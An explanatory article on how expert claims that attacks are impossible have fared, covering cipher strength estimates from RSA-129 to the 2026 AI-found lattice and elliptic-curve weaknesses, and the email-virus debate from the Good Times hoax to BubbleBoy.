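# Expert claims that computer attacks are impossible, and how they turned out

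## What counts as an impossibility claim, and how to score one

In computer security, an impossibility claim is a statement by a qualified person or body that an attack cannot work, that nobody can exploit a given flaw, or that the danger is negligible. Engineers, manufacturers and standards bodies have to make such claims all the time, because a firm that prepared for every imaginable attack would never ship a product. Somebody must decide which attacks not to defend against, and that decision often depends on what an expert says.

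Some of those experts were wrong, a few famously, as researchers or criminals showed by doing what they had ruled out. The best documented cases date from 1977 to 2026 and concern ciphers, email, software bugs, timing measurements, processors and memory chips. Many other claims held. How often such confident claims fail now matters outside ordinary computer security too, because people make similar claims about containment, which is operators' ability to keep an AI system from acting outside the environment they have set for it.

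### The vocabulary

A vulnerability is a flaw that might let someone break a system's security rules, written or unwritten. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the handling of reported flaws, includes bad settings, design decisions and unexpected interactions between systems, as well as coding mistakes. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines a vulnerability more narrowly, as a weakness that someone "could" exploit or trigger. Under that definition, an expert who says nobody can exploit a bug is saying that the bug is not a vulnerability.

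An exploit is a working method that turns a vulnerability into a breach. A proof of concept is a demonstration that an attack works, usually by researchers under test conditions. An attack is in the wild once real attackers use it against real victims. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used. CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* requires reliable evidence that someone ran malicious code on a system without the owner's permission before a flaw qualifies. Failed attempts count, even against a honeypot (a decoy machine that defenders set up to attract attackers), but scanning, security research and proofs of concept do not. CISA's *BOD 22-01*, the directive that orders federal agencies to fix the catalogued flaws, comes with an estimate that attackers had used less than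 4 percent of all known vulnerabilities, in data going back to 2019.

A threat model states what an attacker can do and what the defence must stop. *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations* (Rescorla and Korver, 2003) gives one for people who design internet protocols. It assumes that an attacker has nearly complete control of the line between two computers and can read, alter or forge anything on it, but that nobody has broken into the computers themselves. Rescorla and Korver add that a threat model should also put some threats explicitly out of scope, because a determined enough attacker can beat nearly any system.

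A side channel is information that leaks through physical or timing effects rather than through a system's intended outputs. NIST's *side channel* entry lists running time, memory use, power consumption and electromagnetic emissions as examples, and gives cryptographic keys as the usual target. Attacks that share one of these mechanisms form an attack class.

### Five things experts say

Suppose a company sells an electronic door lock that opens with an eight-digit code, either typed on a keypad or sent by radio from a phone. The lock and its chief engineer are invented.

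The engineer first tells customers that nobody can open the lock without the code. This is a claim that the attack is impossible, so anyone who opens even one lock without the code refutes it.

Then a customer finds that an overlong radio message makes the lock crash and restart. The engineer admits the bug but says nobody can exploit it, because the lock always restarts with the bolt shut. To refute this, someone has to find a message that makes the lock restart with the bolt open, and might have to try a thousand variants first.

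The second denial, that a bug is harmless, is a stronger claim than it sounds. Dullien's *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability* explains why experts "routinely make mistakes" about this. A programmer plans for a program to move among a certain set of states. A bug lets an attacker push it into an unplanned state, and from there every further input acts as an instruction to a machine that nobody designed and nobody has programmed before. An exploit is a program for that machine. An engineer who calls a bug harmless is therefore claiming that no harmful program exists for the machine, without having seen its instructions.

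Such a statement can still be true, and sometimes it can be proved. Dullien built a toy server that stores up to 5,000 passwords, each with a secret attached, and let an attacker choose any one bit in its main memory to flip. One version of the server linked its entries in a chain, with each entry recording where the next one was, and flipping one bit was enough to extract another user's secret. The other version kept its entries in a plain table. Dullien proved that anything an attacker can achieve against this version by flipping a bit, an attacker who can't flip bits can achieve with at most 10,000 extra messages, which is a small gain when there are about four billion possible passwords. The proof covers only this very small program and one carefully described attacker.

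"The attack is only theoretical" is the most ambiguous of the engineer's answers. He may mean that nobody has built the attack, that it works on a laboratory bench but not on a lock in a door, or that no burglar uses it. A bench demonstration disproves only the first claim, and a demonstration on a fitted lock still doesn't disprove the third. Unless someone establishes which he means at the start, he can retreat from one meaning to the next as the evidence comes in.

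Another customer notices that the lock checks digits from left to right and stops at the first wrong one, so it takes a few millionths of a second longer to reject a code that starts correctly. The engineer answers that the effect is too small to matter because random delays in the radio link are much larger. But averaging 10,000 repeated readings shrinks the random noise about a hundredfold and leaves the real difference unchanged. An attacker who takes enough readings can find the digits one at a time, testing at most ten candidates for each of eight positions, or 80 in total instead of 100 million.

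Finally, he says that trying every code would take too many years. His arithmetic is right, since 100 million codes at three seconds each take about nine and a half years. But an attacker who unscrews the lock, copies the scrambled code out of its memory and tests a million guesses a second on a computer would finish in under two minutes. Every estimate in years assumes a method and speed for the attacker, and when the estimate is wrong, that assumption is usually the reason.

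### The assumption that nobody states

The figure of nine and a half years applied only to an attacker using the keypad. If the engineer had said so, customers could have asked what an attacker could do with a screwdriver.

Stated assumptions do fail, but people can see when they do. DFC, a candidate in the US competition for a new standard cipher in the late 1990s, came with a mathematical proof of security against some forms of attack. According to the competition's *Status Report on the First Round*, other cryptographers then attacked reduced versions of the cipher using methods outside the proof's model. The designers acknowledged that provable security "is not a panacea outside its domain of applicability", but maintained that it still added value to a new design. Something similar happened to CompCert, a compiler (a program that translates source code into machine code) whose core had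 been proved correct. According to *The HACMS program*, an account of research on proving software correct, John Regehr reported 325 bugs across various compilers in 2011. The bugs in CompCert were in an unverified part and in the description of the hardware, and so in the proof's assumptions. In six years of processor time, he found no errors in the compiler's verified middle of the kind he found in every other compiler. Stated assumptions can also be revised. Arkko and Farrell proposed changes to Rescorla and Korver's guidelines nearly twenty years later because protocol design had changed.

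Tacit assumptions should be recorded separately from stated claims. A scorer can quote a stated claim, such as the advice that reading an email cannot infect a computer. A tacit assumption has no author, date or stated confidence, and has to be reconstructed after the attack by people who already know the outcome. Every successful attack also violates some assumption of the defenders, so scoring the two together would make experts look wrong every time. Tacit assumptions are still worth recording because they show where experts did not think to look.

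### Why nobody can observe security

Even a precisely worded claim is hard to score. *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016), published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, explains why. Anyone can see that a system is insecure when it fails, but no observation can show that it is secure. Its protection has to last into the future, and a system with no known break may be sound or may not have been examined closely enough.

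Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, puts this in terms of a set Y, which contains all the passwords that no attacker will ever guess. A break-in can show that a password is outside Y, but no observation can show that one is inside it. The claim that a random password longer than 40 characters is enough means that all such passwords are in Y, so it is refuted if one of them is guessed. The claim that such a password is necessary means that Y contains nothing else. To refute that, someone would have to produce a shorter password known to be in Y, and nobody can ever know that. Herley had used a password of six lower-case characters at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but by his own argument this doesn't prove that the password is in Y.

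An impossibility claim is hard to score even when it comes with a mathematical proof. A proof of security starts from assumptions about what attackers cannot do, such as solve a certain problem quickly, and what they can do, such as get hold of a file of scrambled passwords. A successful attack will reveal that the defender underrated the attacker, but nothing will ever reveal that he overrated the attacker.

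One successful attack refutes a reassurance such as "this cannot be broken." Until that happens, a scorer can record only that nobody has broken it yet, however long it has stood.

Warnings have the opposite problem. One attack confirms "this is insecure" or "someone will exploit this", but no number of years without an attack counts against it. Defensive advice therefore accumulates, because new attacks lead to new measures and no observation can show that an old one is unnecessary. Herley's example is the rule that every account needs its own password. For 100 accounts with moderately strong passwords, that means memorising 4,525 random bits, about as much as the first 1,362 places of pi. In the IEEE interview *Cormac Herley Rethinks How We Measure Cybercrime’s Impact and Cybersecurity’s Effectiveness* (2017), he said it had taken decades to discover that much password advice was wrong.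 SecurityWeek quoted CISA as warning that a lack of evidence of exploitation now does not rule out exploitation later, which is correct but compatible with any outcome. By CISA's own figure, if someone had predicted attacks on every known vulnerability, fewer than one in 25 of those predictions would have come true so far, but none of the rest could yet be called wrong.

The remedy for both is to state a deadline or conditions. Herley's argument applies to predictions with no time limit, so a warning with a deadline, such as "burglars will use this within two years", can be refuted. Conditions show where to look for evidence. Passengers on ships with and without lifeboats fare equally well until a ship sinks, so anyone who recommends lifeboats should say that the difference will appear in sinkings. In the interview, Herley summed this up as the habit of describing in advance what evidence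 would change one's mind.

### The test for a case

Researchers have no settled standard to borrow here. Herley and van Oorschot, in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, found little clarity about what "scientific" even means in their field. A NIST paper, *Software Assurance Using Structured Assurance Case Models*, does offer a usable minimum: a claim must be something that people can evaluate as true or false, and the argument for it may carry conditions and assumptions. Experts talking to reporters or posting to mailing lists rarely spell these out, so whoever scores the claim has to recover them. A complete case has seven parts:

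- a dated statement, made before the attack, since "everyone used to think so" is a memory and not a claim
- a qualified speaker, meaning someone whose work covers the system, or a body such as its manufacturer
- exactly what the speaker denied, in the original words where they survive
- the assumption the denial relied on, and whether the speaker stated it
- the result that refuted it, which must be the very thing denied (a burglar who comes through the window refutes nothing about the lock)
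- the delay between the statement and that result
- whether anyone was harmed, or whether the attack stayed a proof of concept

Suppose the engineer said in March 2020 that nobody could exploit the crash, and in September 2023 a student opened a lock on a test bench by sending it a different overlong message. The engineer's claim was false, it was disproved after three and a half years, and the attack has no known victims. If he had said that no burglar would ever use the crash, the student's demonstration would not have disproved his claim.

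### Calibration

A single failed claim is little evidence about the person who made it, because someone who is 99 percent sure should be wrong about once in a hundred such claims. We can instead judge calibration, which is how well stated confidence matches how often the claims made with that confidence prove true.

If well-calibrated experts make 100 claims, each at 99 percent confidence, about one will fail. If ten fail, the experts' error rate was ten times what they stated. Bad luck is a poor explanation, because if each claim independently had a 1 percent chance of failing, ten or more would fail in only about one in 13 million such batches. Three failures would prove little, since three or more would occur in about one batch in thirteen. The difference between 99 and 90 percent grows quickly when a system needs several claims to hold at once. The chance that ten independent claims all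 hold is about 90 percent if each is 99 percent likely to hold, but only 35 percent if each is 90 percent likely.

Security claims are often not independent, though. If all ten failures concerned locks that check digits one at a time, and one student's paper on timing showed how to break them all, the experts made the same mistake ten times, and the odds of one in 13 million no longer apply. Speakers also seldom state their confidence as a number. Taken literally, "impossible" is a claim of 100 percent certainty, which a single counterexample refutes, but many people who use the word would say 99 percent if asked for a number.

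People are often wrong when they say they are certain. The textbook *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* describes 1977 experiments by Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein in which people who said they were 100 percent sure of an answer were right only 70 to 85 percent of the time. The researchers suspected that their subjects might misunderstand probabilities, so they ran another experiment that asked for odds instead. These were quiz questions, so the figures don't show how often security engineers are wrong. Expert bridge players, professional oddsmakers and US weather forecasters, who regularly learn whether they were right, show little or no overconfidence. Security experts can learn from an attack that they were wrong, but they never get confirmation that they were right.

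The other 90 claims in the example may still fail, so ten in a hundred is a minimum, and a fair comparison between groups of claims has to give each group the same number of years in which to fail. Collections of famous mistakes suffer from a selection effect, because people remember the claims that failed and forget the ones that held. Individual cases can show how an expert's reasoning went wrong, but a failure rate has to come from counts that include both kinds of claim, such as those that researchers published between 2008 and 2025.

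## Estimates of how long a cipher would resist, 1977 to 2026

Cryptographers usually express a cipher's strength as the amount of work needed to break it, such as a number of steps or a number of years of computing at a given speed. That figure rests on a hardness assumption, an unproved belief that a mathematical problem takes too long to solve. Hurst (2026) explains in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* that for many ciphers, cryptographers can prove that an efficient attack would also solve a particular mathematical problem efficiently, but how hard that problem is remains an open question.

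### RSA-129

In August 1977 Martin Gardner devoted his column in *Scientific American* to RSA, a new cipher by Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT. Anyone can encrypt a message with a public number, but reading it requires the two prime numbers whose product is that number. Multiplying primes is easy, but recovering them from their product (factoring) was slow with every method known then. Gardner printed a message encrypted with a 129-digit number, since known as RSA-129, and the inventors offered $100 to anyone who could read it. Rivest estimated that factoring a 125-digit number would take about 40 quadrillion years with the best known method and the fastest computers of the day. The column's headline gave the time as "millions of years" and omitted these conditions.

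Derek Atkins, Michael Graff, Arjen Lenstra and Paul Leyland announced the factors in April 1994, less than seventeen years later. About 600 volunteers had lent them some 1,600 computers for eight months. The message read "The magic words are squeamish ossifrage", which the four used as the title of their paper.

The volunteers who factored RSA-129 used the quadratic sieve, a method that Carl Pomerance devised in 1981. Its main idea also works on small numbers, such as 1,649. Dividing 41² by 1,649 leaves a remainder of 32, and dividing 43² leaves 200. Neither remainder is a square, but their product, 6,400, is 80². Multiplying 41 by 43 and dividing by 1,649 leaves 114, so 114² and 80² leave the same remainder. That means 1,649 divides (114 − 80) × (114 + 80), or 34 × 194. The numbers 34 and 1,649 share the factor 17, and dividing 1,649 by 17 gives the other factor, 97. For RSA-129, the volunteers'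 computers collected millions of such remainders, and a large computer then found a combination whose product was a square.

Gardner's column did not show how Rivest reached 40 quadrillion years, but the inventors' own paper, revised in September 1977 and published the next February, helps explain the error. It mentions a method by John Pollard in which the number of steps grows with the fourth root of the number being factored. For RSA-129 that is about 10³² steps, which would take 3 quintillion years at a million steps a second or 3 quadrillion at a billion. Rivest's figure lies between the two, which suggests that he started from a method of this kind, though an arithmetic mistake could also explain it. The paper also gives a formula for Richard Schroeppel's much faster method. At the paper's assumed speed of a million steps a second, the formula gives about 19,000 years for RSA-129.

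The actual computation took about 5,000 MIPS-years, the work a machine running a million instructions a second would do in 5,000 years. The total error can then be split as follows.

| Basis of the figure | Time | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Rivest's estimate in the 1977 column | 40 quadrillion years | |
| Formula in the inventors' paper, a million steps a second | 19,000 years | 2 trillion times |
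| Method used in 1994, a million instructions a second | 5,000 years | 4 times |
| Same method on the volunteers' computers | 8 months | 7,500 times |

Faster hardware accounts for surprisingly little of the error. The last factor combines a 1,600-fold increase in the number of computers with only about a fivefold increase in the speed of each. The factor of four understates the progress in methods, because one step in the formula may take many instructions. But by far the largest part of the error disappeared within about a month of the column, before anyone had built a faster machine or invented the quadratic sieve. Michael Morrison and John Brillhart had described a way of combining squares in 1975, so the methods published by 1977 were already better than a fourth-root method, and the estimate was wrong by the column's own conditions when it appeared.

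The inventors' later estimates were more careful, but one failed for a different reason, the invention of a faster factoring method. They recommended 200-digit numbers, which they expected would take 3.8 billion years, or 1.2 × 10²³ steps, to factor. In 2005 a German team factored a 200-digit number with work equal to about 75 years on one 2.2-gigahertz processor. That is about 5 × 10¹⁸ clock cycles, over 20,000 times fewer than the predicted steps. Most of this reduction came from the number field sieve, which nobody had thought of in 1977.

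### The price of a DES key

In 1977 the US government adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES), whose 56-bit key has about 72 quadrillion possible values. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman calculated the same year that a machine with a million special-purpose chips, costing about $20 million, could try them all in about a day. The National Bureau of Standards, NIST's predecessor, disputed their estimate and kept the key length.

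In 1997 Louis Freeh, the director of the FBI, told Congress that thousands of linked computers might decode a single message in about four months. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, found a DES key in 56 hours with a machine that had cost less than $250,000. The machine tested about 90 billion keys a second and had to search only a quarter of the possible keys.

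The attack required no new mathematics. It was the one Diffie and Hellman had described, and it cost about an eightieth of what they had estimated. Freeh's numbers matched a demonstration on ordinary computers a few months earlier, but he had left out chips built only to test DES keys, which are far cheaper for the job.

### SIKE

A large enough quantum computer would factor numbers quickly, so in 2016 NIST began a public competition for ciphers that such a machine could not break. In July 2022 it chose its first winners and kept four other candidates for a fourth round of study. One of the four, SIKE, had the advantage of short public keys, which took 330 bytes in its smallest version, compared with 800 in the smallest version of the winning rival. SIKE also used different mathematics from that rival, so it would have been a useful backup.

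SIKE's designers intended its smallest version to be about as hard to break as finding a 128-bit key, which would take roughly 10²² years at a billion guesses a second. On 30 July, 25 days after NIST's announcement, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven published *An efficient key recovery attack on SIDH* (SIDH is the key exchange inside SIKE). Their program found the secret key in about an hour on a single core of an ordinary processor. A later version took about ten minutes.

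The secret in SIKE is a route through a huge road network. Each junction is an elliptic curve, a type of equation widely used in cryptography, and each road is a mathematical map from one curve to another. Someone starts at a public junction, makes 137 secret turns with about three choices at each, and announces only the final junction. There are about 10⁶⁵ possible routes, and nobody knows an efficient way to find the right one from its two ends alone.

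SIKE users published more than the two ends of their routes. Two people who want to share a key must combine their routes to arrive at the same place, so each needs to know what the other's route does to certain marked points on the starting curve. Castryck and Decru used those points to check guesses about one small part of the route at a time. For each guess, they glued two curves together into a two-dimensional object. By a theorem Ernst Kani published in 1997, this object splits back into two curves if the guess is right and almost never does otherwise. An attacker could therefore recover the route piece by piece with a few hundred tests instead of 10⁶⁵, just as the burglar could find the door code digit by digit because the lock rejected it at the first wrong one.

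SIKE's designers had stated their assumption that finding the route would be hard even with the marked points. In 2017 Christophe Petit had shown that the points helped an attacker against variants with unusual settings, but his method did not work against SIKE itself. After the break, David Jao, one of SIKE's inventors, said that somebody could have noticed the attack at any time, since the mathematics was decades old. Eleven years without a break were weaker evidence of security than they seemed, because few of the people examining the cipher knew the relevant theorem.

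NIST had not yet adopted SIKE, so the attack harmed no users. The attack also did not solve the problem of finding a route when only its two ends are known.

### Lattices and the Exponential Time Hypothesis

The main ciphers that NIST adopted, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures, are based on lattices. A lattice is a regular grid of points, here in hundreds of dimensions. Finding the grid point nearest to a given spot is easy on squared paper, but very slow in so many dimensions if the grid is described in an unhelpful way. Both ciphers use structured lattices, which have a repeating pattern that makes keys shorter but that an attacker might exploit.

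In 2026 AI systems began finding attacks on ciphers of this kind. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes one on HAWK, a lattice signature scheme that was a candidate in a later NIST competition. According to The Hacker News (2026), the AI model developed and checked the attack in about 60 hours. It cut the estimated work for HAWK-512 from 2¹⁵⁰ to 2¹⁰⁸ basic operations, a factor of about four trillion. HAWK's security estimate had been badly wrong, but using the attack to forge a signature remained impractical for both of the larger versions.

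Then a much more widely used assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, proved false. It concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle with n on-off switches and a list of conditions that each mention three of them, such as "A is on, or B is off, or C is on." The task is to find out whether any setting of the switches meets every condition. Trying all the settings takes 2ⁿ steps, and better methods had only lowered the base, 2. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999 that the time needed would always grow exponentially with n. In October 2026 OpenAI refuted this with a computer-checked proof and a method that its AI had found.

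Neither RSA nor DES depended on this hypothesis, but theorists had used it for decades to argue that other problems were hard, and those arguments lost their support. The refutation soon affected cryptography too. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers called the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), mentions new attacks on structured lattices that build on the refutation. These attacks run on ordinary computers, and the computation they need grows slightly more slowly than exponentially.

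The panel mainly discussed a set of results that Anthropic published on 30 November. Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, reports that unreleased Claude models had found them. The most important is a method by which a quantum computer could solve certain structured-lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time, which means that the number of steps grows far more slowly than exponentially as the lattice gets bigger. For example, when n doubles from 256 to 512, a method that takes 2ⁿ steps goes from 2²⁵⁶ steps to 2⁵¹², while one that takes n to the power log₂ n steps goes from 2⁶⁴ to 2⁸¹.

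Anthropic's results did not break the US standards. The real attack has a far larger exponent than the one in this illustration, and CIRG estimates that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The best earlier attacks need vastly less computation, and they are also far out of reach. In *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (SMBlog, 2026), the computer scientist Steven Bellovin wrote that using the new attack would take a quantum computer "noticeably larger than the size of the universe." The new method's advantage also appears only as n grows, and the standards keep n at 256 and get stronger by adding more blocks of that size.

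The attack does damage the reasoning that made people confident in structured lattices. On the cr.yp.to blog (2026), the cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein had already criticised a 2012 paper that claimed "very strong hardness guarantees" for ring-LWE, one problem of this type. The proof behind this claim assumed that certain other lattice problems are hard, and Bernstein argued that no expert would now advocate relying on that assumption. Bernstein has long criticised structured lattices, but five months after his post, Anthropic's method covered some versions of ring-LWE. According to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, Anthropic said that its results "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices."

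Anthropic reported no better attack of any kind on unstructured lattices, and no better attack by ordinary computers on mainstream lattice ciphers, structured or unstructured. CIRG counted this as meaningful evidence for the security of the unstructured ones. It asked AI companies to publish which attacks they try, which ciphers resist and how much effort they spend on each. This would help others judge how closely a cipher has been examined, a problem that SIKE exposed. The panel also expected someone to improve the new attack soon, but could not say whether that would make the standards easier to break.

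NIST (2026) responded on 3 December that it had assessed the results and "remains confident in the security of our post-quantum cryptography standards." NIST is qualified to make this claim, and a practical attack on ML-KEM or ML-DSA would refute it, though NIST did not quantify its confidence.

### The unpublished weaknesses of December 2026

A separate set of findings may matter sooner. On 2 December US agencies announced that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting some ciphers now in use, but that these were not "an immediate and widespread threat", as Matishak and Martin reported. The next day experts told Geller (2026) that there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. On 5 December Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI that each company's researchers, working independently, had discovered flaws in some ciphers that internet users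 rely on. These flaws lie in the mathematics itself, and they do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. This doesn't quite contradict the experts, because a weakened cipher can still take too much computation to break.

Neither company named a cipher, so outsiders have looked for clues in the NSA's advice. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, noticed that the agency told operators to look for elliptic-curve systems using curves other than the large P-384 and P-521. He concluded that 256-bit curves, including the widely used P-256, are probably broken or much weaker than believed. Hurst is less sure, because earlier NSA guidance already specified P-384 and large RSA keys, so the agency could have given the same advice without any new attack. Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, added that a source he considers reliable had told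 him P-256 was broken. He warned that cryptographers call a cipher broken when it is weaker than expected, even if no one can read a real message.

If Valsorda is right, the error resembles Rivest's. The usual estimate for breaking P-256 is 2¹²⁸ steps, about the square root of the number of possible keys. Engineers chose such short keys because no one knew a faster attack on a well-chosen curve, whereas RSA needs long keys to withstand sieve-based factoring. SMBlog recalls that the NSA urged people to move from RSA to elliptic curves in 2005.

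The evidence may stay private for a while. According to *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026), Reuters had reported by 7 December that the NSA had shut down the AI companies' research on breaking ciphers. The agency was also proposing that any work that continued require security clearances and that it see the findings first. Until someone publishes an attack with its cost, nobody outside the NSA and the companies can say which estimate failed or by how much.

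### What has held

AES, which replaced DES as the US standard in 2001, has held up well. The fastest known attack on the full cipher with a 128-bit key dates from 2011 and is only about four times faster than trying every key. At the speed the Electronic Frontier Foundation's machine tested DES keys, trying every 128-bit AES key would take about 10²⁰ years. Anthropic found a new attack on AES in July 2026, but it works only on versions with fewer rounds of scrambling than the full cipher, and it affected no system in use.

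RSA at its recommended sizes also remains unbroken, though this is somewhat less certain. In 2020 researchers factored a 250-digit number using about 2,700 years of work by a single processor core. The NSA's December 2026 guidance accepts RSA with 3,072-bit (925-digit) numbers as a stopgap. SMBlog infers from this that AI systems have made no progress on factoring. But *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes advice from Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed on the secret findings, to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves is affected.

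NIST no longer relies on either for the long term, because of quantum computers. *NIST IR 8547 Final* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that NIST's October 2026 transition plan deprecates both at every approved key size after 2030. *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the plan disallows them after 2035. Within six weeks of publishing those dates, NIST said it would bring them forward.

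## Reading an email cannot infect a computer, 1994 to 2025

In late 1994 an email began to circulate warning that a message called "Good Times" would erase the hard drive of anyone who read it, and asking people to forward the warning to all their friends. Nobody ever found a copy of the virus. *Good Times Virus Hoax Mini FAQ* (Jones, 1996) dates the story to November 1994 at the latest and lists AT&T, Citibank, Microsoft, NASA and the US Department of Defense among the organisations that reportedly believed it.

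CIAC, the US Energy Department's computer incident team, declared the warning a hoax on 6 December. Covington (1994) copied the bulletin to the security mailing list Bugtraq in *Got this*. CIAC explained that people who saw "Good Times" in a subject line deleted the message unread, believed they had escaped an attack and told others so. One man who had received a similar message checked his computer for the first time in months, found an unrelated virus and blamed the email. PCERT, the incident team at Purdue University, suspected that some people had missed the first advisories because they had set their mail programs to delete anything with "Good Times" in the subject line.

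A longer version soon appeared that falsely attributed the warning to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). According to the copy in *9.350 Internet virus*, the virus could infect a computer without anyone exchanging a program, and an "nth-complexity infinite binary loop" could severely damage the processor.

### What experts answered

Experts denied the hoax in different ways. Eugene Koh, a staff manager at America Online, wrote in The Harvard Crimson in December 1994 that it was "impossible for a user's machine to become infected by a virus" just from reading email. He explained that the contents of an email were text, which the computer simply displayed, and that a user had to download an attached file to catch a virus. Koh made no exceptions and did not limit his claim to a particular time or mail program.

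Other people repeated the claim without qualification. In *A hoax in the post*, James quoted an anonymous newspaper reader who insisted that "it is impossible to catch a virus by reading e-mail." A librarian told The Abbey Newsletter that it was "technically impossible" (*That "Good Times" Virus is a Hoax, After All*, 1995). Neither counts as an expert, but they show how the experts' answer became common knowledge.

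CIAC wrote in its December bulletin that there were, at the time of writing, "no known viruses which can infect merely through reading" an email. Nobody has produced a counterexample to that claim, which covered only viruses known then. Two sentences later CIAC wrote, "Reading a mail message does not execute the mail message," without limiting the claim to a particular time or to particular software.

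When the hoax returned in April 1995, CIAC (1995) narrowed its claim. It said that reading email "using typical mail agents" would not activate anything harmful, because the characters in a message "are displayed, not executed." PCERT issued the most detailed answer on the same day, and AUSCERT's *"Good Times" Virus HOAX returns* (1995) reprinted it for Australian readers. PCERT described two situations in which a message could cause damage, but argued that neither would spread a virus. It then considered a virus that could travel by email, work on any of several dozen operating systems and scores of mail programs, and start when the computer displayed it. PCERT called the possibility that anyone could build such a virus "effectively nil."

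The most careful answer came from a McAfee employee who had previously worked for Symantec, another antivirus company. In the mailing-list post *Re* (1995), he wrote that there was "currently no known mechanism" for such a virus that did not depend on a particular operating system or mail program. He added that Java and LiveScript (an early name for JavaScript) might allow one in future if someone wrote a bad enough mail program. He also mentioned a heated debate about whether an attacker could exploit an undiscovered bug in one company's mail software. Within four years, researchers and virus writers had demonstrated both kinds of attack.

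### Why the denial was sound for plain text

A computer stores both text and instructions as numbers, so whether a number is a letter or an instruction depends on what a program does with it. An ordinary mail program of 1994 looked up a shape for each number and drew it on the screen. It never ran the numbers as instructions, so a message could contain the complete code of a virus without infecting the computer.

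CIAC argued that a virus must run in order to spread and that reading a message does not run it. The first claim follows from what a virus is, but the second only described how mail programs worked, and any programmer could write one that worked differently.

Many MS-DOS computers used a screen driver called ANSI.SYS, which treated certain sequences of characters as commands. A message containing such a sequence could reassign a key so that pressing it later would, for example, delete files. This was the first of PCERT's two exceptions. PCERT argued that this method could not spread a virus because mail systems would probably alter the special characters, the attacker would have to guess which files each computer had, and the user would still have to press the key.

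On the day of CIAC's first bulletin, Theobald (1994), in *Virus's*, recalled that text on the old Apple II could write a command on the screen and make the computer run it, which he called "executable mail!" Emacs, a text editor with its own mail reader, Rmail, may have been another precedent. According to Emacs documentation quoted by Mark (1997) in *Re*, attackers could exploit an Emacs feature by mailing an Rmail user, until a later version fixed the problem. But Friedman (1994), in *Re*, had said that Rmail never had the problem.

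### How messages became programs

PCERT's other exception concerned MIME, a standard that let email carry pictures, sound and formatted documents. A mail program could pass each part of a message to another program able to handle it, and that program might do more than display it. In May 1997 the CERT Coordination Center warned of a flaw in metamail, a package that some mail programs ran automatically. Metamail did not properly check text from message headers, so a sender could make the recipient's computer run a command. The flaw was not a virus, but it disproved CIAC's statement that reading a message does not execute it.

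Word and Excel files could contain macros, small programs meant to automate repetitive work. Kabay says in *Virus Hoaxes* that it was impossible to do harm through a document in 1994, but that Word macros made it possible within a couple of years. By October 1999, macro viruses accounted for at least 1,761 (about 81 percent) of the 2,178 incidents in Virus Bulletin's monthly table (1999). Most macro viruses still needed someone to open an infected document. Even Melissa, which clogged mail systems around the world in March 1999, did nothing until the recipient opened the attachment, so people who followed Koh's advice about attachments from strangers still had some protection.

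In 1998 Marko Laakso and Ari Takanen of the University of Oulu found a different weakness in several mail programs, which set aside a fixed amount of memory for an attachment's name without checking that the name fitted. If the name was too long, the extra characters overwrote neighbouring memory, where the computer might run them as instructions. The CERT Coordination Center (1998) confirmed that a crafted message could run an attacker's code in some circumstances, but knew of no successful attack.

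Sources disagreed about what users had to do to trigger the flaw. Microsoft's *E-mail security issue affects Outlook 98* (1998) says that it took effect when they tried to download, open or launch the attachment. A San Jose Mercury News story, which Harris copied in *E-mail buffer overflow virus is a REAL threat!* (1998), says that in some cases they did not have to open the message. CIAC, which had twice told the public that reading mail was safe, issued an emergency bulletin calling the situation extremely serious. Some people ignored the news because it sounded like the Good Times rumour. PCERT had suggested in 1995 that someone might be spreading that rumour to convince people there was no danger before sending a real attack, though it thought this very unlikely.

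A reader of Route Fifty's *SNEAKER* (1998), a computer advice column, wrote that it sounded "as if fiction has become fact." The columnist's advice included turning off the preview feature in mail programs.

That advice mattered because mail programs had begun to accept messages written in HTML, the language of web pages, so that people could send coloured text and pictures. Web pages can also contain scripts, short programs that run when the page appears, and Microsoft's Outlook and Outlook Express ran scripts in messages too. Displaying a message that contained a script could therefore execute the script, so CIAC's distinction between displaying and executing no longer applied to such messages. Outlook Express also had a preview pane that displayed a message as soon as the user selected it in the list, so a script could run without the user deciding to open the message.

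Microsoft allowed a script in an email to use only Windows components labelled "safe for scripting." The safety of reading email therefore depended on Microsoft labelling every component correctly.

### BubbleBoy

Microsoft had wrongly labelled at least one component, Scriptlet.Typelib, as "safe" even though it could create, change and delete files. Microsoft (1999) published a correction on 31 August and described the danger as coming from web pages. The CERT Coordination Center's *Exploitation of "Scriptlet.Typelib" ActiveX Control* notes that attackers could also exploit the mistake through HTML email.

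Ten weeks later, on 8 November 1999, someone emailed a virus called BubbleBoy to Network Associates, the company that owned McAfee. According to Virus Bulletin's analysis, when the victim viewed the message, its script used Scriptlet.Typelib to put a file in the Windows start-up folder. The script could do nothing more at that point, because Outlook's security checks would have stopped it from sending mail. The next time the computer started, Windows ran the file as one of its own programs, with far fewer restrictions. The file changed the computer's registered owner to "BubbleBoy" and sent the virus to everyone in the victim's Outlook address books.

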